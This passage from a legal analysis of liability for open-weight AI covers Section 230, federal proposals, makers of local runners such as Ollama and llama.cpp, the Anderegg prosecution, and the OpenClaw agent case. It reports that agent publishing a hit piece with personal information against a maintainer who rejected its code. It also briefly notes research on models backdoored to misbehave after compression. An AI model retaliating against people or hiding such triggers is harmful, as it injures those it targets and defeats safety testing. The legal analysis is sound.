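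Section 230 has no such condition. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster posted ads for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained repeatedly as more ads appeared, but a federal appeals court held that America Online was immune even though it had notice. Carson thinks the court may have been wrong, because before 1996 distributors could be liable for harmful material they knew about. The judges feared that services would delete anything that drew a complaint if notice made them liable. A model hub would have the same incentive, and a developer could use complaints to get a rival's model removed.

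Notice works well for an adapter that draws Ultraman, because its purpose is obvious. It works much less well if a family reports that a companion model encouraged their son to harm himself. Under the European rule, the hub would have to decide whether the model is illegal, which is a different question from whether it is dangerous, and even confirming the danger might take hundreds of test conversations. An American hub could ignore the report without losing its immunity.

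The federal Take It Down Act, discussed in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026), requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers images, so a victim may not be able to use it to get an adapter that generates them removed.

### The White House proposal on misuse

The Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States could still enforce general laws against developers, including laws that protect children, protect consumers and prevent fraud.

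It is unclear how these provisions fit together. Negligence is a general law, so a court might let the victims of the Florida State University shooting continue to sue OpenAI. Or it might decide that Congress meant to forbid making OpenAI pay for a shooter's crime. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the framework doesn't make clear what the misuse provision is meant to displace. "Penalize" could mean only fines, or also damages.

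Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the proposal to the legal protection for gun manufacturers. That 2005 federal statute bars most suits over crimes committed with guns but has exceptions, including one for negligent entrustment. The White House, by contrast, has published only one sentence about misuse.

On a broad reading, open-weight developers would benefit most from the proposal, because their main legal risk from powerful models is that a criminal will use a downloaded copy. The proposal would give developers little protection when a teenager harms himself after talking to an inadequately tested model, because no third party has broken the law. It is less clear whether the proposal would cover harm caused by a careless fine-tuner, since negligence may not count as "unlawful conduct".

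The administration mainly argues that fifty different sets of state rules would hold back an industry in which the United States wants to lead. Another argument is that it's unfair to hold developers liable for crimes they did not commit and could not stop. That is persuasive for developers who took reasonable care, but negligence law already protects them. Broad immunity would most benefit developers who carelessly released a model when they could foresee that criminals would use it.

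Carson, who testified two days before the framework appeared, objects to overriding state law before Congress has replaced it. He says this would repeat the mistake of Section 230, which kept courts from developing rules for the harms that online platforms caused. He would accept federal rules that included, for example, compulsory insurance to compensate victims. Tran worries that state legislatures might write only narrow safety rules for fear that a developer would describe anything broader as a penalty for users' behaviour.

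Congress does not appear to have enacted the proposal. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws but create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. No text was public at the time. The duty would cover catastrophic risks, so it might not help someone harmed by a small model on a laptop.

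### Bills to withdraw the immunity

Other members of Congress want to remove this protection. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would exclude claims based on generative AI from the immunity (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023)). The Sunset Section 230 Act, introduced in December 2025, has ten sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress' *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025)) and would repeal the whole statute two years after becoming law. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would also repeal Section 230 and would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. None of these appears to have become law.

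Carson thinks Section 230's current text already excludes a chatbot's output from immunity, but he wants Congress to say so before a court reads the immunity too broadly again. Opponents reply that AI is now part of almost every online service. A critic quoted by Digital Scholarship says an exemption for "the use or provision" of generative AI would "eat the entire law". Cistulli adds in *Generative AI Meets Section 230* that small companies would suffer most because they can least afford to defend lawsuits.

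The critic's objection is particularly strong for model hubs. Letting people download a model, as Hugging Face does, can fairly be called "provision" of generative AI, so a bill aimed at chatbot companies could remove a hub's immunity for other people's uploads. Congress could avoid this by denying immunity only to companies that train a model or run it for customers. Full repeal of Section 230 would also expose hubs to liability. They could still invoke the First Amendment and argue that distributors are liable only for what they know about, but courts have had little reason to develop that rule for online services since *Zeran*. Open-weight developers would lose little, because Section 230 probably doesn't protect them now.

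## Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio: the liability of local software makers

A model file needs a program, called a local runner, to load it, so every harmful reply a model gives on a private computer comes through a runner. Companies based in the United States make some runners, and these companies are easier to sue than an anonymous fine-tuner or a developer in China. No court appears to have ruled on whether a runner's maker is liable for an injury that a model caused on a user's own machine. Lawyers would have to argue from older cases, the most useful of which concern asbestos on ships, a book about mushrooms and the video recorder.

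### What the three programs do

The programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's first Llama model on a laptop. The program also has tools for compressing a developer's weights and converting them into its own file format, GGUF. Hundreds of people have contributed code, many of them without pay.

LM Studio, made by Element Labs, is a desktop app with a chat window. It runs models using llama.cpp or a similar engine from Apple. Users can search Hugging Face for models through the app, which includes some recommended by the company's staff. Ollama began as an easier way to use llama.cpp. It now has its own catalogue, and one command downloads a model from it with settings Ollama chose. Ollama also offers some models on its own servers.

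llama.cpp and Ollama both use the MIT licence, the same one as DeepSeek-R1, which disclaims all liability. LM Studio is free but closed-source, and has its own terms. As with a model's licence, none of these terms bind an injured stranger.

The makers of these programs do up to five jobs. They run models, convert and compress them, offer a catalogue, choose default settings and, in Ollama's case, host models. A maker whose software only runs models is a toolmaker. If it compresses a model, it shares responsibility for the resulting file. If it selects models for a catalogue, it starts to resemble a shop, and if it hosts them, it is a deployer like OpenAI. One company can be a toolmaker for one user and a host for another, so a court would need to know which job led to the harm.

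Negligence could apply to any of these makers, but products liability depends on whether they distribute commercially. Judge Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* would apply to a runner's design at least as well as to Character.AI's. Ollama gives its runner away and sells access to hosted models, so the free program arguably promotes a commercial activity. It would be much harder to treat llama.cpp's unpaid contributors as commercial distributors.

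### A runner that works as intended

Suppose a 16-year-old loads a companion model into a runner, and the model encourages him to harm himself. The runner added nothing to the replies, and another runner would have produced much the same ones from the same file. If his family sues the runner's maker, their complaint is about the model, which someone else made.

Courts have dealt with similar complaints in asbestos cases. Patrick O'Neil served on an American warship and later died of cancer. His family sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves, although other companies had made the asbestos insulation and replacement parts whose dust he breathed. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's supreme court ruled for the defendants, holding that a manufacturer isn't liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it took a substantial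 part in creating the harmful combination.

That rule would protect the maker of a runner well, but other courts have adopted rules that protect manufacturers less. In 2016 New York's highest court held that a valve maker had to warn about other companies' asbestos parts, because its valves couldn't work as intended without such parts. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for injuries at sea in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Under that rule, a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the other part and the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous but no reason to think users will realize this.

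A runner does require a model, but most models are harmless to most people, whereas asbestos dust was dangerous to anyone who breathed enough of it. The maker also doesn't know which model a user will load. The family's claim would be stronger if the maker had advertised its runner to teenagers who wanted a companion. Otherwise, a failure-to-warn claim looks weak even in New York. The family might also argue that the runner should have had a filter, which is a harder question.

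### Conversion and default settings

A software maker has less of a defence when its own work made the model behave worse. In spring 2024, llama.cpp's programmers found that their converter had mishandled the way some newer models, including Llama 3, split text into pieces. Meta, which developed Llama 3, had no part in the mistake. The programmers corrected it and made the program print the warning "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" whenever someone loaded an older file. Someone using a graphical app built on llama.cpp might not have seen the warning, because it appeared in a technical log.

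An injured person could argue that such a file has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its developer's intended design. If a court agreed, and treated the converter's maker as a commercial distributor, the maker's care would not matter. The maker would reply that every file converted in this way had the same fault, so the claim is really about the converter's design. There is no settled rule on which description is right for software.

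Compression can make a model less safe even when it works correctly. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that models compressed to 4 bits per weight mostly stayed as trustworthy as the originals, but at 3 bits they could become much less trustworthy. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed the same year that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone compresses it. A developer's safety tests on the original weights therefore don't prove that the compressed version is safe.

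Most people probably run a compressed version. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of publicly accessible Ollama servers, found that 72 percent of the model versions used 4-bit compression and only 19 percent used 16 bits. If Ollama compresses a model for its catalogue, a reasonable precaution would be to run some safety tests on the original and compressed versions and compare the results. If users compress a model to 3 bits with llama.cpp's tool, the choice is theirs, provided the tool works as its programmers said it would. In either case, an expert could run the harmful conversation through both versions to find out whether compression made a difference.

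Default settings are a subtler problem. According to Ollama's documentation, a model gets a context window of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, unless the user changes it. Many current models can handle far more. When a conversation exceeds the window, the model can no longer use the earliest messages. A user might mention a penicillin allergy at the start of a long conversation and later ask which antibiotic to take. With a larger window, the model might still have been able to use that information.

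Ollama has a good reason to keep the window small, because a larger one needs more memory and many people have modest computers. A jury applying the risk-benefit test might well accept this reason. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the program should display a notice when it drops old messages, since a notice would take almost no memory. Ollama does explain a similar trade-off in its documentation. An optional setting compresses the model's working memory of a conversation to 4 bits, and the documentation warns of a loss of precision that may be more noticeable in long conversations.

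A default can also lead people to run a different model from the one they intended. In January 2025, Ollama's shortest command for DeepSeek-R1 downloaded a model with about seven billion weights, whereas R1 itself has 671 billion. The smaller model was what Sokhansanj calls a distillation, in this case a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Ollama's catalogue listed it as a distilled model, but someone who copied the command from a news article might not have known that. If that person relied on R1's reputation when asking a medical question and came to harm, the claim would concern Ollama's own labelling, for which it could not blame DeepSeek.

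### Catalogues and hosted models

A software maker that offers a catalogue of models acts partly as a shop. Under negligence law, a shop usually doesn't have to test another company's goods unless it has reason to think they are dangerous. Courts have treated publishers leniently too. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that the information in it wasn't a product, though it suggested that software might be one.

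Recommending a model is legally riskier than listing it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that had the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because the seal implied that someone had examined the shoes. A "staff pick" label might likewise imply that someone has examined the model, depending on how the company says it chooses its picks. If the staff only checked that the model ran quickly, the company should say so.

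A seller can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it did nothing wrong, but many states limit this. Texas generally protects sellers who didn't make the product, unless the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. That exception could matter for a software maker that offers many Chinese models, since their developers may be outside the court's jurisdiction. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2021 that Amazon wasn't the seller of another company's goods that it had stored and shipped, because it never held title to them, but it is unclear who holds title to a free download. Section 230 might also protect a software maker that lists other people's models, as it probably protects a model hub.

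Ollama's legal position changes most when it runs a model on its own servers. An older version of its documentation said "No" when asked whether the program sends prompts back to the company. The current version says that Ollama processes prompts and replies for hosted models. Ollama could therefore filter those conversations or close a user's account, and a jury could ask why it hadn't. A product liability claim would also be easier because customers pay for the service, though Ollama could argue, as OpenAI does, that a hosted model is a service and not a product.

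Ollama says it doesn't store or log the content of hosted conversations. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that a family suing over a hosted model might find no transcript, just as if the model had run on a laptop. Ollama would have had the chance to notice the danger, but its own policy would have made that harder to prove. A court might be less sympathetic to Ollama about the missing records than to the maker of a runner that never connected to the internet, although no general rule requires a host to keep its users' conversations.

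Ollama offers local and hosted models through the same program, so users can easily switch between them without thinking about it. Users who want to be certain that they are running models locally can turn off the hosted features, and a lawyer should check that setting before deciding which claims to bring.

### Exposed servers and a security flaw

Someone harmed by a security flaw in a runner has a more conventional complaint. The mistake was in the maker's own code, even if the model worked perfectly.

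By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to other machines, and sometimes to the whole internet, where strangers can use the model without a password. Ollama's documentation explains how to change the setting and uses the value that opens the server as its example for configuring the program on Mac and Linux. The page has no warning about the risk.

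SentinelLABS, working with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity, and more than a third of the total appeared only once. Counts taken at a single time are much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 10,600 servers, and insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, found about 25,000 in April 2026. These figures count exposed servers and don't measure harm. A stranger might only use the owner's electricity to write spam, but nearly half the servers SentinelLABS found ran models that could call tools, which might let an intruder read files or run code.

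In February 2026, Ollama fixed a flaw in the code that loads model files. The flaw let an intruder who could reach a server read fragments of its memory, which might contain other people's conversations or access keys for other services. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera disclosed the flaw on 5 May and estimated that 300,000 servers were exposed at the time.

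A mistake in code isn't automatically negligent, since careful programmers make them too. A plaintiff would have to show that reasonable testing would have found this one. The plaintiff may find it easier to criticize what Ollama did afterwards. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert explains that Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix. When the fix is ready, the team publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Ten weeks passed between Ollama's fix and Cyera's disclosure, so the plaintiff would ask what Ollama told its users during that time. On Mac and Windows, the program downloads updates automatically and asks the user to restart it. Linux users have to run the installer again, so they particularly need to know when an update is urgent.

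Most claims would run into negligence law's limits on the kinds of damage it covers, because a leaked conversation usually causes embarrassment or financial loss rather than physical harm. A claim is more likely to succeed if the leak helps a stalker find someone. Some courts have also relaxed the limits for businesses that sue. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a claim that the security company CrowdStrike was grossly negligent in releasing a faulty update, which crashed millions of computers and forced Delta to cancel thousands of flights.

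The owner of the exposed server may be a more promising defendant than Ollama. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole employees' personal data from a hospital system, and Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of the data it had collected. A clinic that opened its Ollama server to the internet and leaked patients' conversations could face a similar claim. If the clinic then sued Ollama, Ollama would point to the MIT licence and to the clinic's decision to change the setting. If the patients sued Ollama, it couldn't use the licence against them because they never accepted it, but it could still argue that the clinic was mostly to blame.

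### The video recorder, Grokster and Cox

A runner's lawyers would also cite three copyright cases about technology that people can use lawfully or unlawfully. In the first, *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorder to copy television programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment isn't contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch once at a later time, which the Court considered lawful. Sony also had no contact with them after the sale.

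The two file-sharing companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) lost even though they had no central server and couldn't see which files people were copying. Makers of software that runs AI models locally can see about as little of what their users do. Justice David Souter wrote in the opinion (reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization) that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. The plaintiff must show this purpose through clear statements or other active steps.

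The evidence against the companies was strong. StreamCast, one of the two, had planned to advertise itself as the best alternative to Napster, a file-sharing service that record companies were suing. Both companies earned more from advertising as use grew, and neither tried to filter out copyrighted files. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) notes that the lack of a filter alone would not have been enough to make them liable. The U.S. Supreme Court also said that ordinary technical support and product updates don't create liability on their own, which would help companies that maintain and update runners.

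*Cox v. Sony Music* (2026) concerned Cox, an internet provider that had received more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement from record companies over two years. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Supreme Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable because it had neither induced infringement nor provided a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that these are the only two ways to prove the necessary intent.

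An ordinary runner would easily pass this test because people use it to write code, summarize documents and do many other lawful things, but a maker that advertised its runner as a way to produce fake nude pictures of classmates would fail. Other marketing could fall anywhere between these two examples. In 2023 Ollama published a post on running an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. The post was far from StreamCast's advertising, because its examples were harmless questions that the original model had refused, such as how to make very spicy mayonnaise.

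Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* describes potential implications for generative AI services, which are clear enough if a copyright owner sues. But these cases are about when a company is responsible for another person's infringement, so they don't decide whether it is liable when its own carelessness injures someone. If a Betamax had caught fire because of bad wiring, its many lawful uses would not have protected Sony.

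The reasons behind the copyright cases don't apply neatly to tort claims either. In *Sony*, the Court worried that finding infringement would give the studios control over the sale of video recorders, which they hadn't invented. A family that wins damages from the maker of software that runs models wouldn't gain that kind of control. In *Cox*, Justice Thomas was reluctant to extend liability beyond the Court's precedents without instructions from Congress, but state judges made most of tort law and don't need permission from Congress to develop it.

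Ochoa's main criticism of *Cox* shows how different the two areas can be. He says Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, whereas an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its subscribers and can act once it learns that one of them intends to infringe. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, objected that under the majority's rule a provider would escape liability even if a customer announced a plan to pirate music. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accept this but reply that the power company and a shop that sells network cables would escape liability too. They think any other rule would be impossible to administer.

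That may be sensible for pirated music, but tort law sometimes draws the line that Cotropia and Gibson want to avoid, as Florida's supreme court did in a case where K-Mart had sold a rifle to a drunk man. If an Ollama customer wrote to the company that he planned to use a hosted model to find and hurt his ex-wife, *Cox* would be a weak defense against her negligence claim. If he ran the model himself, Ollama's best defense would be that it couldn't have stopped him.

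### Warning, filtering and checking models

The case for warnings is strongest where the maker knows about a danger in its own software. llama.cpp's documentation includes a warning never to run one of its experimental network features on an open network. Ollama could easily add a similar warning to its instructions for opening a server. A general notice that chatbots make mistakes would be just as easy to add but would probably do less good, since most people have seen one and click past it.

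A filter would do more. Small models that detect conversations about self-harm already exist, and a runner could load one alongside the main model. The maker can't see conversations, which is a good reason not to expect it to call the police or notify a parent, but it could still include a filter that runs entirely on the user's machine and reports to nobody. The filter would use memory, slow the model down and sometimes interrupt people with legitimate reasons to discuss self-harm, such as novelists and nurses.

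Users can remove a filter, especially from open-source software. This common objection is strong for criminals, who have every reason to remove the filter, but a lonely teenager who isn't looking for trouble probably wouldn't. People tend to leave settings alone, which may be why SentinelLABS found the same compression format on 48 percent of exposed servers. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers with standard instructions for turning off a model's safeguards, which is a small number, though it counted only the instructions it could see.

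A consumer app with a chat window should arguably have a self-harm filter that is on by default and that adults can switch off. A command-line tool for programmers needs one much less. If other runners have no such filter, a maker could argue that it followed industry practice, but this isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, saying that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

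Adding a filter would expose the maker to some legal risk, because parents might rely on it and sue if it failed. That risk is one reason to favour Sokhansanj's proposals, which include safe computing environments that users can configure and safe harbours that limit liability. Legislators could connect the two, so that a maker with a reasonable default filter would not be liable when the filter missed something or a user switched it off.

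Ollama could run basic safety tests on the models in its catalogue, but no one could test every file that a user might load from Hugging Face. A duty to check models would therefore fall on the software makers that select them, and might lead some of them to drop their catalogues and leave users to find models themselves. Limiting the duty to models that a company recommends or has altered would reduce that risk and fit with *Hanberry*.

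Buytaert mentions that in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bartender can see the customer, but the maker of a local runner is more like a brewery, which doesn't see who drinks its beer. A brewery still has to keep broken glass out of its bottles and label them honestly, and it would be reasonable to expect similar care from a company such as Ollama or Element Labs.

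It would be harsh to expect the same from everyone who writes code for llama.cpp. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers from claims of ordinary negligence, but only if they work for a nonprofit organization or a government body, so it may not cover someone who contributes code independently. Suing individual contributors would recover little money and discourage others from fixing bugs. The companies that build consumer apps on llama.cpp are better able to test those apps. They also choose the default settings, write the instructions, and can buy insurance.

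## People who run models themselves: the Anderegg prosecution and the OpenClaw agent

The maker of a local runner can usually argue that the user chose the model and decided what to do with it. Most people would accept that argument if the user misused the model on purpose. It is harder to say how much blame someone deserves for letting a model act unsupervised. The Anderegg case, a federal prosecution in Wisconsin, concerns deliberate misuse, while the OpenClaw case, a dispute over rejected computer code, concerns poor supervision.

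### United States v. Anderegg

Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to generate obscene images of minors. They charged him under section 1466A of the federal criminal code, a 2003 law that covers computer-generated images even if the child shown doesn't exist. They concede that none of the images in the charges shows a real child. The four counts are for producing such images, distributing them, sending them to someone under 16 and possessing them.

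The trial judge dismissed the possession count on constitutional grounds but left the other three in place, and the government appealed. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* on 25 August 2026. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to sexual images of real children, because the state was trying to protect the children in them.

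Prosecutors wanted generated images treated the same way. They argued, for example, that abusers could use them to groom children, and that it is getting harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. The court explained that the Supreme Court had already rejected these arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), according to the full opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors also stressed the case's links to interstate commerce, and planned to prove that Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The court thought this made no difference, since the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

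Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court, because generated images now look real. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Court to clarify the law. The Court does not appear to have taken the case by early December. Under the ruling, the government can still try Anderegg on the other three counts.

The decision may protect local users less than it seems to, because anyone who generates an illegal image at home has also produced it, and the court did not decide whether the Constitution protects production. The right to possess obscene material at home also doesn't include a right to send it across state lines, so someone who used a hosted image generator, which delivers its pictures over the internet, might have a weaker argument than Anderegg.

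The indictment names Anderegg, not Stability AI or whoever made the extra components he allegedly added to Stable Diffusion. One would expect this in a criminal case, because prosecutors look first for the person who knew what was happening. Every count accuses Anderegg of acting "knowingly", and a company that publishes a general image generator doesn't know what each user does with it. Injured people, unlike prosecutors, need a defendant who can pay damages, which helps explain why the three Tennessee teenagers added Stability to their lawsuit. The choice of defendant in *Anderegg* is therefore weak evidence about who would have to pay in a civil case.

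The police found Anderegg through a hosted service. Meta reported Instagram messages in which the sender had allegedly explained that he used Stable Diffusion, and officers then searched Anderegg's home and laptop. If he had kept the images to himself, Meta would have had nothing to report. A private plaintiff can't search a stranger's home, but a conviction would help their case, because American courts often treat facts proved at a criminal trial as settled in a later civil suit.

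### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and helps decide which code changes to accept. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that the maintainers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code, so they had begun to require a human who could show that they understood each change.

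In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change that offered a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. Willison (2026) reports in *12th February 2026* that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* adds that the post accused him of discrimination and used personal information about him from the web. A later post contained an apology.

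MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model act through online accounts. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* explains that users give an agent a personality and some goals, then release it to work across the internet with little oversight. Most of the evidence about MJ Rathbun comes from Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

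The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously within about a week and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment from someone, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied, "you should act more professional". They kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

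The agent's personality came from a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The file also prohibited it from being an asshole or leaking private information. OpenClaw's default version of this file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

It isn't clear which model wrote the post. The operator switched between several models from different companies and has not said whether any had open weights. The affair is therefore evidence about unsupervised agents in general rather than open-weight models in particular. However, OpenClaw can also use a model running on the owner's computer, and The Shamblog points out that the big AI companies' safety filters won't help in that case.

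The operator's story may also be untrue. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests that software was running it. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

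### Did the operator publish the post?

Shambaugh doesn't appear to have sued anyone. If he did, he would probably claim defamation, because negligence law mainly covers physical harm and courts are reluctant to let plaintiffs use it to avoid the special rules of defamation law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, a plaintiff in the United States must prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging factual claim to someone else (called "publication"). The plaintiff must also prove that the defendant was at fault and that harm resulted.

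Much of the post was probably opinion. Shambaugh had rejected the code because no human took responsibility for it, and whether that is prejudice against AI is a matter of judgement. But he says the agent's posts also contained obvious factual errors, and he could sue over any that damaged his reputation.

Under the older Restatement, a person can publish a statement negligently as well as intentionally, for example by leaving a defamatory letter where others are likely to read it. The operator would deny having published anything, but had the agent set up a website, told it to blog and discouraged it from asking before it replied to people. If failing to check the agent's posts was careless, that probably counts as publishing them.

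The media lawyer Matthew Harrison takes a similar view of broadcasters. He argues in *Industry Views* (Harrison, 2026) that whoever makes an AI-written accusation public is liable for it, and that failing to check it against readily available sources may be negligent. But a broadcaster decides to repeat the accusation, whereas this operator may not have known it existed. Canadian law may be stricter. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* suggests that courts there could find that someone assisted in a defamatory publication by giving an agent certain goals or omitting safeguards.

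The operator's position is weaker for the period after they learned of the post. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a tavern's owners could be liable for a defamatory message someone had written on the men's room wall if they knew about it and didn't remove it within a reasonable time. MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the blog and knew people were complaining, but the post stayed up even after the apology.

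Section 230 would probably not protect the operator, because it covers words that come from another person or entity, and an AI agent is neither. To use it, the operator would have to persuade a court that the company behind the model was the post's author.

Shambaugh would also have to prove fault. Private claimants in America need only show negligence, as UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) explains. Public figures have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and an operator who had never read the post would have a good defence. Shambaugh was probably a private figure. The publicity that followed the attack shouldn't change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't make someone a public figure by defaming them.

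OpenAI's victory over Mark Walters would be of limited use to the operator. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, says the judgment raised important questions about publication, reasonable reliance and disclaimers. ChatGPT made its false claim to one journalist, who did not believe it and had seen OpenAI's warnings, whereas someone who finds a blog post through a search engine may have seen no warning.

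### How much supervision was reasonable?

The operator's best argument is that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Shambaugh himself calls it the first of its kind, and the agent's instructions were fairly tame. But liability only requires that the general type of harm was foreseeable. Walters had sued OpenAI in 2023, and by 2026 it was common knowledge that language models make false statements about real people. An agent with strong opinions, a blog and orders to answer its critics was likely to publish such a statement eventually.

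Supervision would also have taken little time, since the post was about 1,100 words long and could be read in perhaps five minutes. The operator could reasonably let the agent submit code unattended, because a maintainer would check it before using it. Nobody checked the blog, so a careful operator would have approved at least the posts that discussed a named person. The operator would find it especially hard to justify leaving the agent unsupervised after the attack.

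Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, is more sympathetic to users. Yao compares someone who sets an agent a goal and lets it choose the means to a client who hires an independent contractor, and clients usually aren't liable for a contractor's methods. An agent that abandons its assigned goal altogether is, for Yao, like an employee on a "frolic", a private venture for which the employer isn't responsible. In both cases, much of the liability would move to the agent's developer or to whoever deployed it.

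These comparisons don't work well for MJ Rathbun. Someone injured by a contractor, or by an employee on a frolic, can sue the person who injured them, but nobody can sue an AI agent. OpenClaw is free software, so it isn't clear that its developers would be liable under products liability law. If the operator weren't liable either, Shambaugh might have no claim against anyone.

Yao does accept that an operator's liability should depend on how much autonomy they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs, a test close to ordinary negligence. Yao also proposes that agents should describe any irreversible or legally risky act and ask for confirmation before doing it. This would be a sensible default for OpenClaw. Users could remove it because the software is open source, but an operator who did would find it hard to claim they had taken reasonable care.

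### California's AB 316

A California statute known as AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute therefore covers developers and fine-tuners as well as people who run models at home.

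The bill was uncontroversial by its final Assembly vote, which LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records as 78 to 0. Its sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had chatbots in mind. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm.

AB 316 doesn't remove other defences. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, evidence of other people's fault. MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't escape liability by arguing that the agent wrote the post on its own, but could argue that no careful person would have expected it to. Much of the same evidence supports both arguments, so judges may have trouble separating them.

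AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so a plaintiff must still prove everything the underlying claim requires, such as carelessness and causation. An open-weight developer can still blame a fine-tuner who removed the safeguards or a user whose conduct nobody could have foreseen, and those were always its best arguments. Arguing that the AI acted autonomously was a poor defence even before the statute, because American law doesn't treat software as a person who can be held liable. In *Moffatt*, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's similar suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

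It is also uncertain whether AB 316 would apply to Shambaugh's case. That depends on which state's law governs the claim, and the public doesn't know where the operator lives.

### When suing the user achieves little

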